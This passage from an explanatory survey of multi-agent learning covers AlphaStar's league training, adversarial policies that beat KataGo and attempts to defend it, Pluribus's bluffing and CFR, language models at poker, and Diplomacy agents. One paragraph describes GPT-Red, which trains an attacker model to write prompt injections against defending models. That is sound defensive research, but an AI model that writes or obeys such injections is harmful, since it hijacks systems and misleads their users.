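Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in smaller experiments with one race, one map and 10 billion steps of training. They rated the agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603.

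The first comparison varied the opponents and left out the exploiters. It also measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past agents equally | 1143 | About 70% |
| All past agents, hard ones favoured | 1273 | About 70% |
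| Half latest agents, half hard past agents | 1540 | About 70% |

Plain self-play learned quickly and came close to the highest rating, but on average some earlier version of the agent beat it more often than not. When both sides stop using a strategy, the agent is no longer rewarded for defending against it, and later training can overwrite that defence. This loss barely lowers the rating, which depends on results against many opponents, only one of which uses the forgotten strategy.

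Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A second measure, in which the best mixture of players from one league plays the best mixture from another, rose from 6 percent to 35 percent and then to 62 percent. The ratings may somewhat overstate the benefit of adding exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run.

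Human data made the largest difference of all.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from imitation | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |

Without human games, the agent did worse than the built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418, though it might have discovered more in a much longer run. Competition added only 84 points to imitation until the agents were constrained to stay close to human play, after which it added several hundred. Programs for the board game Diplomacy rely on a similar constraint. Training against adaptive rivals therefore helped AlphaStar mainly in combination with records of human play. This is encouraging for training language models in games, since they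 also begin with imitation, but it makes AlphaStar a poor example of skill arising from competition alone.

### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts and with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. After 27 days of league training, it ranked in the top 0.5 percent of players. After 44 days, it reached Grandmaster, the highest tier, with all three races. The ranking covered about 90,000 active players on the European server.

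Its results within the league look like escalation among the main agents, with cycling mostly where exploiters were involved. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left.

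That evidence is limited because the exploiters started from the same imitation-trained networks as the agents they attacked. In a further test, the main agents also improved against 17 opponents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with aircraft, but DeepMind's method had produced those opponents too. The human players came from outside that process and did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

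An earlier population borrowed more from evolution. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents for Capture the Flag, a team game in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Winning is a rare event that depends on thousands of earlier actions, so each agent also had its own internal rewards, which evolved across the population during training. Hunger and fear play a similar role in animals, guiding behaviour long before its effect on reproduction is known. The agents won more often than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates.

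### Opponents that win by falling over

An exploiter inside a league has to share computing power with the other agents and soon has to start again, whereas outside researchers can freeze a finished champion and train a new opponent against it for as long as they like. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, did this with simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47 percent of the time, while a blocker trained against the frozen runner won 86 percent, after less than 3 percent as much training as the runner had received.

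The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues found that seeing the fallen blocker disrupted the runner's policy. When they hid the blocker's movements from the runner by replacing its position with a typical starting one, the runner won 99 percent of its games against the fallen blocker, although hiding a normal blocker in the same way made the runner lose more often.

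The blocker had learned to take particular positions to which the runner responded badly. The runner had never seen such an opponent, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1 percent of games. The same was true in a sumo game, though in a penalty shootout such opponents won between 30 and 50 percent.

Gleave and colleagues then let the runner practise against the fallen blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10 percent. But a new blocker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner up. A runner that practised only against the fallen blocker also forgot how to play against a normal one.

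### A ring of stones that beats KataGo

These runners were far from human ability, so a stronger program might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends largely on how many positions it examines.

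The attacking program, or adversary, trained on games against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so it started against early versions and moved to later ones as its play improved.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Because this was close to a technicality, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

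Repeating the training against this patched version produced a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo without the patch when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

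The adversary beats KataGo but is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes a cycle, since KataGo beats professionals. In a population of the adversary, KataGo and one amateur who always beat the adversary and always lost to KataGo, the Nash equilibrium strategy would be to choose each program about 34 percent of the time and the amateur 32 percent. A trainer who ranked these players by skill and dropped the weakest would lose the adversary, the only one that could beat KataGo.

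Cycles should become rare near perfect play in a game like Go if the spinning-top account is right. KataGo seems to be a counterexample, unless it is still well below perfect play even though no human can match it.

People can use the trick too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In an online discussion named after him, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one participant mentioned that a mid-ranked amateur (5 kyu) had also reported a success. By contrast, the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, received two free stones when he played an official match against KataGo in 2026. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he got them because humans can no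 longer compete with top programs on even terms.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. After a few months, the original adversary could hardly win. But the developer, who posts as lightvector, expected in the same discussion thread that the improved network would be "still quite exploitable" by a player who kept the decisive moment far enough away.

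Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual network, which gradually combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

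| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | A different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
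| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, a new kind of exploit, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

The nine rounds were an explicit arms race, and Tseng and colleagues matched the attackers and defenders from all rounds against one another. Given at least a little search, defenders typically beat every attacker from earlier rounds, and attackers also did well against earlier defenders. In a time-shift test on bacteria and phages, this would count as escalation. But nine rounds of escalation can still leave most of the possible attacks unexplored. The attacker trained separately from those rounds needed less than 5 percent of the defender's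 computing to win 81 percent of its games, and it too used a ring.

The defence did help when KataGo searched more. The same attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions a move, and more training hardly improved this. Attacks on the defended programs generally took more computing than before. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing over the nine rounds as learning to defend against them.

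The transformer was also vulnerable, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way, so it may settle on a method of judging groups of stones that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. KataGo presumably seldom builds such rings against itself, and two copies with the same flaw can't exploit it in each other.

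All these win rates describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has gone on training since then.

### Exploiters since 2024

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes experiments on StarCraft II maps, again found that retraining victims against known attackers gave no lasting protection. The victims' defences collapsed when the attackers retrained and the number of attackers changed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods for training agents in a two-player game, took the highest-rated agent from each and trained a new exploiter against it. Every exploiter won more than half its games, so none of the methods had come close to an equilibrium. Against one method's agents, the exploiters won 96 percent of games playing one side and 91 percent playing the other.

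But self-play can reduce these weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker and trains by a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium. Exploiters trained against an early version gained about 1 unit a round. Against later versions they gained only about 0.25. This is good evidence of progress, but it gives only a lower limit on Solly's weakness, because a better exploiter might gain more. KataGo, for example, had been in public use for about three years before anyone trained the adversary that beat it.

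Another approach is to add unusual opponents to the training population. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league of strong players, its own past versions, and deliberately weak players that its designers wrote by hand to resemble common types of human player. A league of only strong players would never include an opponent like the one that beat KataGo. But hand-written opponents can cover only the weaknesses that their designers think of, and larger populations take more computation to train. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that returns diminish as populations grow.

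Games with shared interests need a different method, since an agent rewarded for making its partner fail may sabotage the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a way to search for a partner's weaknesses without this sabotage. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar partners, for example in a cooperative cooking game.

*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the approach to language models, training an attacking model together with several defending ones. The attacker writes prompt injections, text meant to make a model follow the wrong instructions. The defenders improved fairly steadily against attacks left out of their training. Attackers trained against a fixed defender mainly learned to beat that one, while training against several defenders led to more varied attacks. These results are the best recent evidence that training against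 adaptive rivals can help with unfamiliar ones. The test was still easier than the one KataGo failed, in which the attacker could train against the finished defender.

### New predators and new parasites

An agent that is strong within its training population may still lose to unfamiliar opponents, and something similar happens to animals. Birds on islands without ground predators may do very well for thousands of years, then decline quickly when people bring rats or cats, because the birds evolved among different rivals.

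The comparison with KataGo is loose, however. A cat hunts well almost anywhere and did not evolve to catch those particular birds, whereas the adversary was trained specifically to beat KataGo and loses to ordinary Go players. The blockers that moved at random also show that a strange opponent isn't necessarily dangerous.

A parasite is a closer match for an exploiter. It doesn't need to be strong in general, only to fit its host, and it can go through many generations while an individual host barely changes. But hosts differ from one another, and their populations evolve in response. Copies of a frozen program like KataGo are more like genetically identical crops than a group of primates, because they all have the same weakness and an attack that works on one works on all of them.

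Animals can also adapt within a lifetime. A person who loses to the ring trick can watch for it in the next game, while a frozen copy of KataGo will lose to it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating a program while its attackers are still learning, which would give the program a chance to adapt to a new attacker before that attacker has finished learning how to beat it.

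## Poker: bluffing learned from self-play

KataGo's self-play left it with a weakness that an outsider could find. Programs for two-player poker aim for a Nash equilibrium, which leaves no such weakness in a two-player zero-sum game. In poker this requires bluffing, or betting on a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with a better one will fold. The programs learn to bluff without human examples. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), note that people learned to beat the top StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs with practice, and suggest that this may be because their training was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

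### Why an unbeatable strategy has to bluff

Suppose two players have put a total of 1 into the pot. One of them, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and only the bettor sees the hand. The bettor can bet 1 or check, which means betting nothing and comparing hands. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. The bettor should always bet a winning hand, but how often to bet a losing one is less obvious.

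Let $b$ be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller risks 1 to win 2 (the pot and the bet), so a call is worth on average

$$2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1,$$

while folding is worth 0. If more than a third of bets are bluffs, the other player should always call, and if fewer are, always fold. Only at exactly one third does neither reply do better.

Now let $c$ be the chance of a call. With a losing hand, checking earns 0, while a bluff wins 1 if the other player folds and loses 1 if they call, so it is worth

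$$(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c.$$

The expected gain from bluffing is zero when the other player calls half the time. The bettor should bluff with every losing hand if the other player calls less often than that, and never bluff if they call more often.

Since half the hands are losers, the bettor reaches one bluff in three bets by betting half of them.

| Bettor's strategy | Best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
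|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 0.5 |
| Bluff with half the losing hands | Any | 0.75 |
| Bluff with every losing hand | Always call | 0.5 |

At equilibrium, the bluffs earn nothing on average. They are worthwhile because they make the other player call half the time, which earns the bettor more from winning hands. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) describes John von Neumann's fuller model, in which hands vary continuously in strength. The bettor again bluffs with some hands, and at the edge of that range, bluffing and checking earn the same on average.

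### Learning from regret

Real poker has too many situations to solve by hand. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the player's current strategy did.

1. Start with a strategy that chooses every action at random.
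2. Simulate a hand between copies of the current strategy. For each decision one player made, work out what every available action would have earned.
3. Subtract what the current strategy earns on average at that point, and add the difference to the action's running total.
4. From then on, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative.
5. Do the same for the other players, repeat many times, and keep the average of all the strategies used.

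The second step is possible because the program knows how its copies would have replied. If $v^t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in round $t$ and $v^t$ is the value of the strategy, the total regret and the next strategy are

$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v^t(a) - v^t\big], \qquad \sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(a'),0)}.$$

For example, suppose a bettor in the small game above has a losing hand, with a total regret of 3 for bluffing and 1 for checking. The bettor therefore bluffs 75 percent of the time. If the other player calls 70 percent of bets, a bluff is worth 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, a check is worth 0, and the strategy averages 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.3. The regret for bluffing changes by −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the regret for checking by +0.3. The new totals are 2.9 and 1.3, so the bettor now bluffs 69 percent of the time.

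In a full game, CFR keeps separate totals for each situation that a player can tell apart from the others. It weights each update by how likely the cards and the other players' choices are to lead to that situation. The weight leaves out the player's own choices, so situations the player rarely enters still get updates, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

Minimizing regret through self-play is enough to produce bluffing. If the program bets only its winning hands, the opposing copy builds up regret for calling and learns to fold. Each time the program then checks a losing hand, its regret for not bluffing grows, because a bluff would have won the pot. Once it bluffs too much, calling becomes profitable again. The current strategies may keep swinging in this way, but their average settles down, as in fictitious play.

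The reason is that the players' winnings cancel out in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's average regret is above $\epsilon$. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than $\epsilon$ above their actual winnings against the second player's average strategy, and the same is true for the second player. Adding these two limits cancels the actual winnings, so neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by changing strategy while the other keeps to their average strategy. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, though CFR is much faster in practice.

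### Pluribus

In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional poker players over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Computing its strategies took about 15 million core-hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). Libratus's creators, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, then built Pluribus to play the six-player game.

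Pluribus first computed a "blueprint", a stored strategy for the whole game, by playing against five copies of itself with a form of CFR. This took eight days, or 12,400 core-hours, on one 64-core server that would have cost about $144 to rent. To make the game manageable, Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treated similar hands, such as a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight, as identical.

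Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first of a hand's four betting rounds, then searches for a better strategy in the situation it has reached. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and assume that both sides play well afterwards, but this fails when players hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as anything else if the opponent is assumed to mix evenly, but a real opponent could switch to paper. Pluribus therefore allows each player four ways of continuing: the blueprint, a version that folds more often, one that calls more often, and one that raises more often. An unbalanced plan would do badly against at least one of these. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding.

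Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The win rates below are in big blinds per 100 hands, corrected to remove much of the effect of luck. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Format | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five people | 13, taking turns | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
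| Five copies of Pluribus, one person | 2, with 5,000 hands each | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Both results are statistically significant in the one-tailed tests that Brown and Sandholm used, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. But a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.1 to 9.7, which includes zero. Facebook AI (2019), which helped develop Pluribus, reports a later match between five copies of Pluribus and Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker. He lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, so the result is not statistically distinguishable from a tie. Pluribus was probably better than most of these players, but the margin is very uncertain.

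### Why there is no guarantee with six players

The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium applies only to two-player games in which one player's winnings equal the other's losses. It fails with six players, because what one player loses may go to any of the other five. CFR still guarantees that, in the long run, each player does as well on average as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight.

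In a game with more than two players, even finding a true equilibrium would not necessarily protect a player, because the others might be playing different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which lemonade sellers choose places on a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. If the ring is a clock face and there are three sellers, the equilibria include 12, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and 2, 6 and 10. If each seller works out a different one, they might end up at 12, 5 and 6, with two of them almost side by side. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

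Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat strong human players. This may have worked partly because poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude. Facebook AI acknowledges that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days the professionals had to look for weaknesses. Brown told Popular Science that the players had found no weaknesses they could exploit (*Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*). KataGo faced a harder test from programs trained specifically to beat it.

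### An arms race that comes to rest

CFR begins much like an arms race, in which a change in how often one player bluffs makes it worthwhile for the other to change how often they call. In the two-player game, this ends once both sides reach equilibrium, after which further training can't improve their strategies. The right share of bluffs depends only on the sizes of the pot and the bet.

Dawkins and Krebs accepted that an arms race can settle. The race between bluffing and calling can settle because bluffing, like deception in McNally and Jackson's model, works less well as it becomes more common. But the small poker game is like matching pennies, so under the replicator equation the rates of bluffing and calling would cycle forever. CFR avoids this cycling because the program plays the average of its past strategies, whereas animals inherit only the strategies that survive.

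Pluribus also plays a fixed strategy, whatever its opponents do. If the other player in the small game calls only 20 percent of bets, the equilibrium bettor still earns 0.75 on average. A bettor who noticed this and bluffed with every losing hand would earn 0.9, but only 0.5 if the opponent caught on and always called. Brown and Sandholm give this risk as one reason not to adapt. The other reason they give is that known methods of exploiting opponents need too many hands to compete with people.

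Pluribus has only the partial history of interaction that self-play provides, and its games against people did not change its strategy. Libratus, by contrast, repaired its strategy overnight between sessions, according to Undark's *The Deck Is Not Rigged* (2020). Social animals need more than this because they can often recognise a particular rival and remember what worked against it.

### Whether an equilibrium bluff is deception

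According to Popular Science, Brown thinks the program treats a bluff only as a way to make an opponent fold, not as a lie. Bluffing keeps the program unpredictable, because if it bet only good hands, opponents would always fold. There is a good case for this view, since a bet does not assert anything, all the players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and an opponent who knows the equilibrium can accurately estimate how many bets are bluffs.

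That estimate is accurate only on average. In the small game, the bettor is dealt a losing hand half the time, but only a third of bets are made with one. Each bluff therefore makes the other player wrongly more confident that the bettor has the winning hand, and the bettor profits if the other player folds. This fits the definition of tactical deception that biologists apply to primates. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on another poker program, opens with a remark by von Neumann that puts bluffing alongside "little tactics of deception".

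The disagreement is largely about whether deception requires an intention. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test for language models, scores bluffs higher when the model's written reasoning shows that it knew its hand was weak. Pluribus writes no reasoning, so it can't be scored this way. A player can also know that its hand is weak without meaning to mislead. On Mitchell's scale, Pluribus fits the third level, behaviour learned because it is rewarded.

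But Pluribus does take account of what its opponents could infer, which Byrne's screaming monkey may not do. It tracks how likely it would be to have reached the current point with each possible hand, which is what an opponent who knew its strategy should believe about its cards. Brown and Sandholm built this in, so it is not evidence that self-play leads to an understanding of other minds. It does show that a program can bluff well and account for its opponents' inferences without any plan written in words that someone could read.

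### Language models at the poker table

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bluffing, but in 2025 this had not made them good at poker. Silver reports in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* that he asked OpenAI's o3 to simulate a hand and it got almost everything wrong.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, without tools, against GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned by self-play and stays close to equilibrium. The researchers work for the company that sells the program. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same opponent and also gave them rules, written by expert players, that picked out the relevant advice for each decision.

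| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| A player that folds whenever it faces a bet | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

For comparison, strong professionals typically win about 5 against their usual opponents. Some of the models' mistakes were basic. In about 2 percent of hands, GPT-5.3 got wrong whether its two cards were of the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and reasoned as if it had only a king and a queen. Li and colleagues think the models have learned the right principles but often apply the wrong one, which would explain why the expert rules more than halved GPT-5.5's losses.

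The models also mix their actions too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it cannot take advantage of this. Likewise, an equilibrium bettor in the small game wins 0.75 whether its opponent always calls or always folds. The models may therefore be easier to beat than the table suggests.

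In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 20,000 hands against each of the others, in sessions of 100. The models could adapt within a session because they saw its record so far, including both players' cards. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. GPT-5.2's margin is almost ten times Pluribus's against five professionals, mostly because its opponents were weaker. GPT-5 mini won most of its matches against two models that ranked above it, which is a hint of cycling.

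Models' actions may also conflict with their stated beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small models play five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate request, estimated what its opponent was hiding. Depending on the model, the action was a best response to that estimate only 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance. The two requests described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch, and larger models may do better.

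These results do not show that language models need self-play to learn poker. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 lost about 90% less to GTO Wizard AI than GPT-4 did, and written advice then helped as well. Balanced bluffing is harder to learn from text, because a player who has read that one bet in three should be a bluff still has to choose at random when to bluff. Long experience against real opponents doesn't guarantee that skill either. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon University that the program's main strength was mixing strategies, and that most people can't do this consistently.

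## Diplomacy: why playing against copies is not enough

Poker players seldom gain by helping one another, so Pluribus could do well without learning how people cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, players who never cooperate rarely win. A program that learned Diplomacy only through self-play learned to cooperate in ways that worked with its own copies but much less well with other players. The programs that later did better with people kept their play close to that in records of human games.

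### Promises that nothing enforces

Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who may promise one another anything. Then all the players write their orders and reveal them at the same time.

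Players order each army or fleet to hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit. A player can support someone else's unit, and an attack on a defended place normally fails without support, so players spend much of their talk on who will help whom. Nothing enforces these agreements, so a player who promised to support an ally can attack that ally instead, and the ally finds out only when everybody reveals their orders.

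Diplomacy is closer to life in a social group than any of the other games discussed so far. The total score is fixed, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, and each player needs the trust of people who have reason to be suspicious.

Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and can signal only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives a player with $C_i$ centres a share of $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 percent.

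### DORA, an agent that learned without people

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with many units often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations. One of DORA's networks proposes promising combinations, and another estimates how good a position is for each player. On each turn, DORA treats the proposals as a small one-move game and finds an approximate equilibrium by regret minimization, as poker programs do. It then trains both networks on the result. To find combinations that the first network has missed, DORA changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time.

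DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria, which suits self-play because it is zero-sum. It played 26 games against some of the best human players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. Correcting for luck lowers its overall average from 87 to 78 percent. However, an agent trained to exploit DORA's weaknesses beat it about 90 percent of the time.

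In the seven-player game, the results depended on who the other six players were. Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that combines imitation of human games with search. They also trained a third agent in almost the same way as DORA, but started from networks trained on human games.

| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
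| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Six DORAs together are almost unbeatable, but a single DORA does slightly worse than average among players with human habits. It does even worse among copies of a DORA trained a second time with only the random numbers changed. Lanctot and colleagues had found the same kind of drop in performance in laser tag. DORA therefore has trouble with any player who learned separately, not just with people.

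### How two perfect strategies can fail together

Allies in Diplomacy can fail for the same reason as Brown and Sandholm's lemonade sellers, because each has learned a different equilibrium.

Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. They can take it if one moves in and the other supports that move. If both move, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. It is an equilibrium for the eastern unit to move and the western one to support, and so is the reverse. Copies that train together settle on one of these and succeed every time. They will always fail with a partner who has settled on the other, even though each strategy works perfectly among its own copies. More self-play does not help, because the copies already receive the full reward. If two separately trained players settled ten such situations at random, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance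 of agreeing on all ten.

Language is the clearest case, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English, so they could not talk to an English speaker however long they trained.

Biologists call a strategy that resists newcomers in this way evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare alternative cannot spread in a population that uses it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the test of one player against six roughly measures this kind of stability. Two populations can each be stable with different conventions, and competition within either one gives its members no reason to adopt the other's. An arms race needs something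 to improve against, which a convention that everyone already follows does not provide.

### A penalty for departing from human play

The obvious alternative is to imitate people. But imitation tends to produce players weaker than the people they imitate, especially in games that require planning. Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. Let $\tau$ be the anchor policy, a network's estimate of how often people choose each move in a given situation. A player chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

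$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected value of move $a$. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the player chooses moves exactly as often as people do and grows as the two policies move apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. This requires $u(a) - \lambda\log[\pi(a)/\tau(a)]$ to be the same for all moves, which gives

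$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

For example, suppose people choose one move 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent, but the rarer move is worth 1 and the common one 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rarer move has a weight of $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$ and the common one 0.9, so the player chooses the rarer move 45 percent of the time.

| $\lambda$ | How often the player chooses the rarer, better move |
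|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% |

The formula has an exact counterpart in biology, the replicator equation. If each type's fitness $f$ stays fixed, this equation multiplies the type's share of the population by $e^{ft}$ after time $t$, then rescales the shares to add up to one. piKL therefore gives the same result as selection that starts from human habits and runs for a time of $1/\lambda$. As in the replicator equation, a move that people never make keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

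In a real game, the value of a move depends on what the other players do. The method therefore predicts everyone's moves with the formula, recalculates the values from those predictions, and repeats this many times, averaging as it goes.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on no-press Diplomacy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did, but scored 1.4 times as much against opponents that only imitated. With a much smaller penalty for departing from human play, $\lambda = 0.001$, it was slightly stronger and better at predicting people than the same search without a penalty. Staying slightly closer to human play thus made the program stronger, presumably because it could anticipate opponents that behaved like people. DORA, by comparison, predicted only 29 percent of human orders correctly.

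AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, but mainly to help it explore and keep its strategies varied. In Diplomacy, the penalty also helps the agent predict what potential partners will do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the same approach in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and keeps the anchor fixed so that the agent doesn't gradually move away from human conventions during training.

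### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then used piKL in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It models other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws a different $\lambda$ for each when it predicts their moves. For its own moves it uses a very small $\lambda$, so it can choose a strong reply that people rarely make.

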